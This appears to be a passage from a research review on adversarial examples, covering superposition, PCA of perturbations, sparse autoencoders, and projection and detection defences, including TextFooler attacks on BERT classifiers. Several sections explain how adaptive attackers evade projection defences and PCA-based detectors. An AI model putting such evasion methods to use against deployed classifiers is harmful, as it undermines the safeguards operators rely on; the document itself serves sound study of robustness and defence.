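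This is a global linear decomposition with a single direction, but it is in pixel space and follows from the assumption that leads to a linear boundary. The proof also requires the perturbation to shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the number of training images, N, grows, but practical attacks don't shrink this way. In experiments with real networks, Kumano and colleagues got 42.8% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on L2 perturbations with fixed targets, close to the original 43.7%. With L0 perturbations, which change only a few pixels, they still got 16.8%. When they added the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs, accuracy was about 30% on handwritten digits but no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

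In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) dropped the condition on the images and proved a similar result for any data distribution, provided the network is wide enough. The perturbation is still approximately a weighted sum of training images, but the weights now depend on the image being attacked. The perturbations still contain information about the class but no longer all lie along one direction.

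In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) prove, for a two-layer network and artificial data, that training on attacked images strengthens robust features and suppresses non-robust ones. This result also supports the distinction between the two kinds of feature.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a purely geometric explanation of the relabelling experiment, without any hidden class patterns. It models natural images as a thin sheet in pixel space. A trained classifier's boundary runs close to the sheet, dipping just below the cat images and rising just above the guacamole images. An attack pushes a cat image down through the boundary, and the result is labelled "guacamole" in the relabelling experiment. A new network trained on many such images places its boundary slightly above the displaced cats but below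 the clean ones, so it labels the clean ones "cat".

In an idealised version of this picture, all clean images have a height of exactly zero, so height can't predict their class and isn't a useful feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. We can't distinguish the two accounts from the relabelling experiment alone. We would also need to measure whether clean images of different classes differ along the directions that attacks use.

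### The directions a network classifies with

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) provides evidence from networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each class, the researchers used DeepFool to move images from other classes to the boundary, then computed the matrix of second derivatives of the difference between the two class scores. They averaged these matrices and ranked the eigenvectors, which are directions in pixel space, by how strongly the boundary curves along them.

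Moving along the most curved directions changed the class in a similar way for most images. One CIFAR-10 direction, which looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes, made the network classify a deer and many other images as "frog". Adding the pattern had almost the same effect as subtracting it. A shift in one fixed direction, as in the translation account, would not capture this symmetry.

The researchers then kept only the part of each test image that lies along a chosen set of directions. Keeping a relatively small number of strongly curved directions often preserved most of a network's accuracy, while keeping the flattest ones preserved little. Perturbations from several attacks also lay mainly along the curved directions. A simpler method gave the same pattern. It stacks the DeepFool perturbations of many images in a matrix, computes the matrix's singular vectors, and projects clean images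 onto the leading ones. So the directions that attacks use most are also the ones the network needs to classify clean images. This counts against the idealised sheet, in which clean images don't differ along the directions of attack.

When the researchers confined DeepFool to different subspaces of the pixel space, it needed the smallest perturbations in those where the projected photographs still showed a recognisable object, and larger ones where people could no longer recognise it. A perturbation can therefore be too faint to see and still lie in a subspace that contains most of what people see in the photograph.

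If attacks and classification rely on the same directions, removing them should reduce accuracy. The researchers tested this indirectly by shrinking 2,000 ImageNet pictures and enlarging them again before passing them to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The fooling rates are for perturbations made against the unmodified network, then scaled up by the factor shown.

| Width after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, original length | 3 times as long | 10 times as long |
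|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (unchanged) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 88.95% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 77.90% | 95.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 59.95% | 88.30% |

Shrinking the pictures to 100 pixels lowered accuracy by almost 10 percentage points and seemed to block more than half of the attacks. But perturbations ten times as long fooled the network in 88.30% of cases, and even these were only about 1.5% of the length of an average picture. Shrinking removes all fine detail, not only the vulnerable directions, so this is a rough test of the claim, and the projection experiments are better evidence.

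### Many directions can carry the information

A few directions can be enough for one trained network even if the data contain many more. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) ran PCA on the CIFAR-10 images and trained new networks on only selected components.

| Components kept (of 3,072) | Share of the variance | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
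| 1–16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% |

Using the 16 largest components, a network could fit at least 99% of its training images, but it classified new images poorly. The 2,560 components from 513 onwards contain almost none of the variance but nearly all of the information an ordinary network needs. They are an example of useful, non-robust features, and Nakkiran's objection doesn't apply to them because they are linear directions in the data. Clean images vary so little along these directions that a small perturbation can overwrite the information they contain.

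Prach and Lampert also show why a network might rely on such directions even when a robust alternative exists. In their artificial problem, one tiny input value determines the label. The large input values also determine it, but through a rule that takes exponentially many examples to learn. Without that many examples, any method that ignores the tiny value does little better than guessing.

The experiment leaves no reason to expect only a few useful patterns in pixel space, though it doesn't show how many of the 2,560 components a network needs or which of them attacks change. A late layer is different, because a classifier has to combine all its evidence into one score per class. Thousands of faint pixel patterns that each favour "taxi" could push the activations along the same few directions. The latent perturbations would then be concentrated and shared, as Mikriukov and colleagues claim.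 Each direction would carry information about taxis, but it would be the sum of so many patterns that no single name would fit it.

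## Can one direction hide many overlapping features?

A direction could also be hard to name because it is the sum of many features that each have a clear meaning. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. An active feature then makes every feature that overlaps with it look slightly active too, an effect called interference. If attacks work through interference, the few latent directions that PCA finds may reveal little about what the attacks changed.

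### Small overlaps add up

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features, x, into a narrower layer, h, and then reconstruct it. The networks compute h = Wx and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature in the narrow layer.

The network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. The overlaps then did little harm because two features were rarely active together.

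An attacker can deliberately activate many overlapping features together. Without superposition, the first row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, …), so only the first input affects the first output. With superposition, the row is roughly (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so small changes to the other inputs also move the first output. If k unit vectors are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared entries of each row add up to k/m. Ignoring the ReLU, the best L2 attack then moves an output √(k/m) times as far as a change of the same size to that feature's own input. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this factor is only 2.2. Under an L∞ limit, the factor is the sum of the entries' absolute values, so 99 overlaps of 0.2 make the attack about 21 times as strong as changing the feature's own input alone.

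Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of this applies to real networks, because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

### Five classes on a circle

Stevinson and colleagues turned the suggestion into a precise prediction. Their study exists in two versions, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* and the later one from 2026. They consider a network that compresses its input with a matrix W_e, giving h = W_e x, and computes the score of class k as w_k · h. A perturbation δ changes the lead of class k over class j by

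(w_k − w_j) · W_e δ = [W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)] · δ.

A dot product with a fixed vector is largest when the two vectors are parallel. The best perturbation of a given L2 length is therefore proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

If the last layer is linear, any successful attack must move the latent representation along w_k − w_j. Multiplying this direction by W_eᵀ converts it into input changes. Input i changes in proportion to v_i · (w_k − w_j), where v_i is that input's latent direction.

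Take five classes with one input each, and let the correct class be the one with the largest input. The layer has two dimensions, and the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72° apart. Let w_k equal v_k, as Stevinson and colleagues found in their trained networks. For an attack from class 0 to class 1, the formula gives:

| Input | Angle of its direction | Relative change | Share of the effect on the lead |
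|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0° | −0.69 | 14% |
| Class 1 | 72° | +0.69 | 14% |
| Class 2 | 144° | +1.12 | 36% |
| Class 3 | 216° | 0 | 0% |
| Class 4 | 288° | −1.12 | 36% |

The largest changes fall on classes 2 and 4, which are neither the source nor the target of the attack. Raising the input of class 1 by one unit adds 1 to the score of class 1, but interference also adds 0.31 to the score of class 0, so class 1's lead over class 0 grows by only 0.69. Raising the input of class 2 by one unit adds 0.31 to the score of class 1 and subtracts 0.81 from the score of class 0, which increases the lead by 1.12.

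Suppose the clean input is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). A perturbation of length 0.37 makes classes 0 and 1 tie, and a slightly longer one makes the network predict class 1. At the tie the input is about (0.86, 0.14, 0.22, 0, −0.22), so class 0 is still clearly the correct answer. If the layer had five dimensions and perpendicular directions, a tie would require a perturbation of length 0.71, which would make the first two entries of the input equal.

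In the layer, the whole attack is a shift along one direction, v₁ − v₀. PCA without centring would need only one component to describe any number of these attacks, even though four of the five inputs have changed. The label "more class 1, less class 0" would correctly describe this component's effect but leave out 72% of its cause.

The formula gives the best direction for one pair of classes and does not account for the others. For an attack from class 0 to class 2, the straight path in the layer passes through the region of class 1, so the network predicts class 1 before it can predict class 2. Stevinson and colleagues note that PGD handles these intervening classes by recomputing the gradient at every step.

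### Do trained networks follow the formula?

Stevinson and colleagues tested the formula on a larger version of this task. Each class had several inputs, most of them zero, and the correct class was the one whose inputs had the largest sum. The table shows the average cosine similarity between successful PGD perturbations and the predicted ones.

| Classes | Dimensions | PGD and prediction | Random perturbation and prediction |
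|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

This agreement is close to guaranteed because the main networks had no non-linear step before the scores. PGD follows the gradient, which in such a network is W_eᵀ times a mixture of differences between the class vectors. The formula also holds without superposition, but the perturbation then changes only the inputs of the source and target classes. The high cosines therefore confirm the algebra but don't show that interference causes the vulnerability.

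Experiments that varied the interference are more informative. When networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned perpendicular directions for the classes, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any perturbation size tested. However, Stevinson and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the correct answer stays the same, so a network that computes every sum exactly can't fail. In another experiment, they forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between two of the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

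They also kept the layer at two dimensions and added classes. With uncorrelated inputs and a perturbation size of 0.1, the share of correct answers that survived an attack was 100% with two classes, 88.1% with four, 75.4% with six and 56.3% with eight. With more classes, the second-largest sum is also more likely to be close to the largest, so part of this decline may not come from interference.

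### The same plane, different attacks

An appendix to the 2026 version describes two models that share a principal subspace and its rank but are vulnerable to different attacks. The circle shows how this can happen when the five positions stay the same but the order of the classes around it changes from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. The table compares the best attacks from class 0 to class 1.

| Input | First model | Reordered model |
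|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | −0.69 | −1.81 |
| Class 1 | +0.69 | +1.81 |
| Class 2 | +1.12 | −1.12 |
| Class 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 4 | −1.12 | +1.12 |

If the five inputs vary independently and equally, the activations of both models fill the same plane with the same variance in every direction, so PCA can't distinguish the models. PCA on the latent perturbations can't distinguish them either, because the best attacks for all 20 ordered pairs of classes also spread evenly over the plane in both models. Yet the two attacks in the table are exactly perpendicular, and the first model's attack has no effect on the second model because its contributions to the reordered layer add up to zero.

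A low-rank result from PCA doesn't show which features an attack used. PCA finds the subspace that the perturbations occupy, but an attack depends on the directions of individual features within that subspace. In superposition, there are more of these directions than PCA can return.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that PCA might still be safe on data in which only one set of correlated features is active. Features that often occur together tend to get nearly perpendicular directions. In a network with two sets of ten correlated features and only ten dimensions, each set formed its own nearly perpendicular basis. Attacks are unlikely to meet this condition, because they can change features from both sets at once, and the interference is between the sets.

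### Shared angles and transfer

In the reordered example, an attack on one model does nothing to the other. The opposite case is a rotation. If the feature directions of a second network are those of the first, all multiplied by the same orthogonal matrix Q, its best perturbation is

(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j),

which is identical to the first network's. Transfer therefore depends on the angles between features and not on which channels represent them. By comparing the angles between components, we could also extend the similarity maps of Mikriukov and colleagues from one network to several.

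Stevinson and colleagues propose that correlations in the training data determine these angles. They trained pairs of networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starting points. In one condition the inputs were independent, in another the inputs of paired classes became active together, and in a third the activity followed a cycle through all the classes. The similarity score for each pair is the correlation between the two networks' tables of angles.

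| Correlations in the data | Similarity of the angles | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 18% |
| Paired classes | 0.47 | 32% |
| Cycle through all classes | 0.88 | 94% |

In the 2026 version, the rise is even steeper, from 5% to 98%. This explains transfer without requiring two networks to learn the same quirks by chance. It is also compatible with the view that networks share non-robust features, since both accounts trace transfer to the training data. But the three conditions differ in their data as well as their angles. Comparing pairs of networks within one condition would separate the effect of the angles from that of the data, and with independent inputs the similarity varied enough between pairs (a standard deviation of 0.14) to try this.

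### Image classifiers with an added bottleneck

To test the account on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a narrow bottleneck followed by a linear layer. When the bottleneck has fewer than ten dimensions, the directions of the ten classes have to overlap. The survival columns show the share of correct answers that stayed correct under PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.01 or 0.05, and the last column shows the average transfer between networks at 0.01.

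| Dimensions | Accuracy on clean images | Survival at 0.01 | Survival at 0.05 | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 61.7% | 4.9% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 67% | 69.6% | 6.7% | 44.6% |
| 5 | 76% | 77.0% | 9.3% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 81% | 81.8% | 10.5% | 42.1% |

Narrower bottlenecks made the networks more vulnerable, and the attacks transferred more often. But narrower bottlenecks also lowered clean accuracy, so the remaining correct answers were probably easier to flip to begin with. Dividing by clean accuracy, as the researchers did, doesn't correct for that.

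The last row is more relevant to ordinary networks. Ten dimensions can hold ten perpendicular class directions, yet an attack with a limit of 0.05 turned almost 90% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Overlap between classes in the bottleneck therefore doesn't explain most of the vulnerability. Overlap between other features in earlier layers could, but this experiment neither controls nor measures that.

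The 2026 version also reports that, in image classifiers, the correlation between the geometry of the classes and the attacks fell from 0.89 with the narrowest bottleneck to 0.16 as the bottleneck widened. The account therefore predicts attacks well only where the researchers used a narrow bottleneck to force the overlap.

Better training can also remove the structure. Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet images and reached close to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ten classes were about equally spaced in the bottleneck, in an order that differed between runs. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 had placed classes they confused, such as cats and dogs, close together, which gave separate networks similar class angles. A network that hardly ever confuses classes lacks this pattern. Attacks still transfer between accurate ImageNet classifiers, so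 class angles in the last layer can't fully explain transfer.

### Does training against attacks reduce superposition?

If superposition causes vulnerability, networks trained on attacked inputs should learn to use less of it. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly. Superposition fell, but eliminating it required attacks 80% the length of an average input.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test more thoroughly, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on features that were active between 10% and 100% of the time. As the features became rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.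 These networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested which features disappear in the same kind of network. In one experiment, 30 features had values up to 6 and 70 had values up to 0.2. After training on attacks, the network had dropped exactly the 70 small features at each of the four sparsity levels tested. Elimadi concludes that networks become robust by giving up non-robust features and therefore need less superposition. But the set-up made any other result unlikely. The attacks were 10% of the average input length, so we estimate their length at roughly 0.9 to 1.4. An attacker could therefore change a small feature by several times its largest possible value, and no network could have restored it reliably.

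Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ResNet18s with different degrees of robustness. With the same number of dictionary entries per vector, the approximation error was lower for the more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust training confined the activations to fewer dimensions, which would also make them easier to approximate, whatever the number of features per dimension.

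*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports a much smaller advantage. The error was 2.65% lower for a robust model than for a standard one, though it was lower in all three training runs. Normalising the activations widened the gap to about 12%, so its size depends heavily on the scale used.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a conflicting result with a different measure. They calculate the share p_i of the autoencoder's total activation that belongs to each dictionary entry, and define the effective number of features as

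F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

If four entries have equal shares of the activation, the feature count F is four, but if one entry has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value.

Adversarial training did not always reduce superposition. Robust networks used a larger effective number of features on simple tasks with plenty of capacity, and a smaller number on hard tasks or with little capacity. The pattern held for several architectures, including ResNet-18. Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability. The results do rule out the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition, but a network might still become robust by rearranging its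 features so that the remaining overlaps are harder to exploit, as Gorton and Lewis suspected from the exceptions in their own results.

### Counting features under attack

If attacks exploit interference, attacked images should also activate more features than clean images do. Gorton and Lewis counted the active dictionary entries in a ResNet18, using 100,000 images per condition. Their one-step attack was the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

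| Part of the network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, PGD-perturbed images activated 2.8 times as many entries as clean images did. This is consistent with the finding that the perturbations of many images share a few directions, because hundreds of overlapping features can add up to one shift.

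Gorton and Lewis give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Those are the widths of ResNet50, while the stages of ResNet18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512. Either the reported widths are wrong or the activations didn't come from ResNet18. This affects how we read the result, because 351 active entries would equal 69% of the dimensions in a layer with 512 channels but only 17% in one with 2,048. It also determines which of the PCA results from Mikriukov and colleagues is the right comparison.

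The one-step attack raised the count in the last stage by only 2%. If every attack depended on many interfering features there, this one should have raised the count more, unless it rarely succeeded. Gorton and Lewis suggest that repeated steps exploit interference more effectively, but they don't report success rates.

A more basic problem is that the autoencoders were trained on clean images. An attacked image can produce activations unlike any in the training data, and an autoencoder may need many dictionary entries to approximate them even if the network processes them as one simple shift. An entry also typically becomes active when its input exceeds a threshold, so lengthening an activation vector can activate more entries without changing the vector's direction. Adding random vectors as long as the attack's shift to the clean activations would show how much of the factor of 2.8 comes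 from these effects.

In a related check on a CLIP vision transformer, Stevinson and colleagues selected images that the network classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked. They then replaced the activations of one layer at a time with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured the network's accuracy.

| Images | No autoencoder | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
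| Clean | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| With random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

In layers 2, 5 and 8, the autoencoder preserved the cause of almost all the errors. It was least reliable in layer 11, where attacks have the most effect. There it undid 11% of the attacks but also broke 14% of the clean classifications. The random noise is a weak control because it barely affected accuracy, and noise generally moves activations much less than an attack of the same size. Handling noisy images well therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder can handle activations far from their usual range.

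Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove that the attack used the dictionary entries in it. In the circle example, suppose the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) is attacked until classes 0 and 1 tie. The attacked activation vector is then 0.5v₀ + 0.5v₁. An autoencoder whose dictionary holds all five true directions, and which selects the sparsest non-negative sum, would return just these two. The reconstruction has no error and the network gives the same scores, but the reconstruction omits the two largest input changes, to classes 2 and 4. Sparsity works well for clean inputs, which activate few features, but an attack spreads small changes over many.

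### Vulnerable without superposition

A network can be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations without superposition. Stevinson and colleagues trained a network to add two whole numbers and return the remainder after division by 113, which it did with 100% accuracy. It learned to represent each number by sines and cosines at about seven frequencies, all in perpendicular directions, and combined them using the trigonometric rules for sums of angles.

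Small changes to one of the two inputs still caused errors. The successful perturbations contained the frequencies the network had learned, and none transferred to networks that had learned other frequencies. The researchers used only these frequencies, without gradients, to build an attack on the sum 0 + 0 that succeeded with a perturbation of length 0.22. PGD, a gradient-based attack, required a length of 0.17. Changing a single entry of the input required 0.97, and changing all entries equally required 6.20.

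Training with a mathematical guarantee of robustness raised accuracy from 0% to 85% against attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.005. Larger attacks still succeeded by using the same frequencies.

This is the clearest case so far of attacks built from a small set of identifiable directions, though the network is also the least like an image classifier. There are about fourteen directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Attacking along only one of them is not enough, because the other frequencies still support the correct answer.

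## What could defenders and attackers do with a shared set of directions?

Mikriukov and colleagues suggested several uses for their directions: detecting attacks, removing the adversarial part of a layer's activations, designing stronger attacks, and retraining networks on those attacks. They didn't test these uses, but other researchers have tried similar ideas. Removing directions can work as a defense only if attacks use few of them and the network can still work without those few, because the defense removes them from clean inputs too.

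### Removing what clean text doesn't use

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried removal on text classifiers in *Subspace Defense*. They used BERT, a language model that turns a text into one feature vector, followed by a linear classifier. Attacks on such models change words or characters instead of pixels. TextFooler, for example, replaces important words with synonyms until the prediction changes.

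Zheng and colleagues computed the singular values of three matrices, one each for the clean features, the attacked features and the differences between them, using SST-2, a collection of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. The singular values fell off faster for the clean features and the differences than for the attacked features. The researchers concluded that clean features and perturbations each occupy a small subspace, and that the two subspaces barely overlap.

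If that is right, projection can remove most of a perturbation. Let the columns of V_p be the p directions in which the clean features vary most. The defence replaces a feature vector h with

V_p V_pᵀ h,

which keeps only the part of h along those directions. A few dimensions were enough to keep accuracy high, and the projection made attacks less successful without stopping them completely. Projecting onto the leading directions of the attacked features didn't help.

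Zheng and colleagues then trained a version of this defence. One linear layer compresses the features to a few dimensions, and another expands them back. One penalty keeps the result close to the original features, and another makes the kept and discarded parts statistically independent. The model also trains on attacked inputs. Compressing to between 5 and 10 dimensions worked best on the datasets they plotted. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on film reviews (IMDB), news articles (AG News) and SST-2.

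| Training | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.3% | 14.7% | 6.1% |
| Attacked inputs only | 34.7% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| Attacked inputs and projection, no independence penalty | 41.3% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
| Projection and independence penalty, no attacked inputs | 45.5% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 49.3% | 46.3% |

(A second table in the study gives the last figure as 43.6%, perhaps because two digits were swapped.) Compared with ordinary training, the full method lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean text from AG News and SST-2, and gained slightly on clean text from IMDB.

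Without the independence penalty, adding the projection to training on attacked inputs changed accuracy by only +6.6, +4.1 and −2.9 points. The large gains appeared only with the penalty, although Zheng and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the projection. The results show that training a narrow linear bottleneck can make a classifier harder to attack, but they are weaker evidence about where perturbations lie in an ordinary BERT model.

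### What decay curves can't show

Singular values measure how much a set of vectors varies along its main directions, but not where those directions point. Rotating all the perturbations in feature space would change their directions but not their singular values. The curve for the attacked features adds some information, because each attacked vector is the sum of a clean vector and a perturbation. Even so, all three curves can look as Zheng and colleagues describe when the overlap is complete.

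Suppose a feature space has ten dimensions. Positive sentences have the value +10 along the first direction and negative ones −10, with equally many of each, and the features have a variance of 1 along each of the other nine directions. The first direction then accounts for 100/109, or 92%, of the clean variance. An attack that stops just past the class boundary might move positive sentences from +10 to −1 and negative ones from −10 to +1. All the perturbations lie along the first direction, so one component describes them completely. But the attacked features have a variance of 1 in all ten directions, so their singular values are all equal.

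Every perturbation in this example lies along the leading clean direction, so projecting onto the clean subspace would remove none of it. The example is plausible because TextFooler also stops as soon as the prediction changes. The projection succeeded in the actual experiment, which suggests that real perturbations lie partly outside the leading clean directions, but the curves alone can't show this.

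Principal angles would test the overlap between the clean and perturbation subspaces. If the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors that span the clean subspace, and the columns of B do the same for the perturbations, then the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019) uses the largest principal angle to measure the distance between subspaces. The smallest angle is more relevant to a claim of minimal overlap, because a single shared direction may be enough for an attack. The measurement is practical, since *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks* (2021) reports such angles between the principal subspaces of different networks' features.

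We also want to know what share of the perturbations' squared length lies inside the clean subspace. The standard BERT model has 768 feature dimensions, so a 10-dimensional subspace would contain about 1.3% of a random vector's squared length. A much higher share for the perturbations would contradict the claim of minimal overlap.

### An attacker who knows the projection

Write w for the difference between the target and source classes' weight vectors, P for the projection, and d for the latent perturbation. With a linear classifier, the attack changes the target's lead by

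w · d = w · Pd + w · (d − Pd).

The defence removes the second term. That term matters only if w has a component outside the clean subspace, that is, if the classifier responds to directions in which clean inputs hardly vary. Removing this sensitivity reduces accuracy only slightly.

The first term remains, and an attacker who knows P can concentrate on it. The defended classifier behaves like an ordinary one with weights Pw, which can't be zero if it is to tell the two classes apart. If the clean features lie entirely in the kept subspace, the shortest successful shift in feature space becomes ‖w‖/‖Pw‖ times as long. A projection that removes half of w's squared length therefore makes this shift only 1.41 times as long.

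In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) tried this kind of attack on image classifiers. They projected the last-layer features of a ResNet-18 onto selected principal directions of the clean features. For each class, they ranked the directions by multiplying the feature variance along each one by the square of the class's weight along it. They then ran PGD on CIFAR-10 against both the original network and the projected one, with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

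| | Ordinary training | Training on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without projection | 95.3% | 83.5% |
| Clean accuracy with projection | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| Under attack, no projection | 1.0% | 42.2% |
| Under attack, attacker ignores the projection | 10.4% | 46.0% |
| Under attack, attacker targets the projection | 4.4% | 43.3% |

The defence lost about two thirds of its benefit in both networks when the attacker took the projection into account. The attacks on the projected version of the ordinary network also reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.00%. Perturbations optimised only for their effect along the kept directions were therefore enough to fool the undefended network.

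The ordinary network's loss of clean accuracy is consistent with the argument in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that a network can't suppress its vulnerable directions and keep its full accuracy. A system with a simpler task may be able to discard more, as *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) argues for systems that only have to recognise whether an input belongs to one known class.

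Projecting the pixels has the same weakness. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested classifiers that receive only the leading principal components of images of handwritten digits. Fooling a fully connected network with 25 components required perturbations almost three times as long as fooling one with all 784. But the 25-component network was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network. Putting the projection in front of a convolutional network made no difference to its robustness.

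Zheng and colleagues tested their defence with TextFooler and two other attacks that query the defended model and react to its answers, which is a stricter test than replaying old attacks. On SST-2, the average number of TextFooler queries rose from 90.5 to 167.3. However, these attacks search through word and character changes by fixed rules, and Zheng and colleagues report no attack designed around the projection. A stronger attacker might push accuracy well below 46.3%.

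A defender can respond by keeping the attacker from knowing the projection. *GraCIAS* (2020) describes a defence that filters an image in several random ways and projects it onto the subspace that the filtered copies span. The defence also varies the number of dimensions at random, because an attacker could easily estimate a fixed number. Randomness makes any single gradient less reliable, but an attacker can average gradients over many random draws.

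### Detecting a shift without the clean image

Detection is also difficult because a detector receives only the attacked activations, with no clean ones for comparison. If an attack moves a fire truck's activations along the directions that separate taxis from fire trucks, they look like a taxi's. A shared direction can reveal an attack only if clean inputs rarely vary along it, and an attacker who knows this can try to avoid that direction.

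Some networks seem to have such directions. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images separate in the later, lowest-variance principal components of the activations in a ResNet18's first convolutional layer, though the cause of this separation matters as much as its size.

Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that looks for a similar pattern in the pixels. It worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of its images are almost always zero. The last 74 principal components are concentrated there and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, so any attack that changes the edge stands out. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between attacked and clean images. Even on MNIST, attacks that changed only the leading components got past the detector.

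Carlini and Wagner tested another detector that is more relevant to latent directions because it uses PCA on a network's hidden layers. Its designers had reported that its first stage caught 80% of attacked ImageNet pictures with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner tested it on smaller images with their own attack, which wasn't designed to avoid detection. The first stage caught 62% of attacked MNIST digits but also flagged 37% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% of attacked images and flagged 40% of clean ones. The original result evidently didn't extend to every attack and dataset.

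Some studies do not run the harder test of attacks that try to evade detection. *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2019), for example, leaves such attacks to future work.

### Searching a smaller space

Attackers can benefit from shared directions even if the directions aren't indispensable. Many attackers can't compute gradients because they see only the network's answers, and they have to find useful pixel changes by trial and error. A random direction among n pixel values captures, on average, 1/n of the gradient's squared length. If a k-dimensional subspace contains a share s of that squared length, a random direction within it captures s/k. The search therefore improves by a factor of

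s·n/k.

With 1% of the dimensions and 20% of the gradient's squared length, this factor is 20. A random subspace gives no such advantage.

Liu and colleagues learned a subspace from the gradients of one network and used it to attack others. Using the subspace in one existing attack on a ResNet-50 that classifies birds lowered the median L2 length of the perturbations from 2.64 to 0.82. Fooling about a third of the test images within a fixed limit took fewer than 1,000 queries instead of about 10,000. The median length fell less for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, from 1.63 to 1.07.

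So different networks have enough in common for an attacker to learn from one and attack another, but this isn't good evidence for a linear decomposition. The successful subspace came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses the gradients non-linearly. When Liu and colleagues used PCA instead, the attack did about as well as it did with no subspace. The PCA version was also a poor test of whether a few directions are enough, since it kept 9,024 components from the gradients of 9,000 images.

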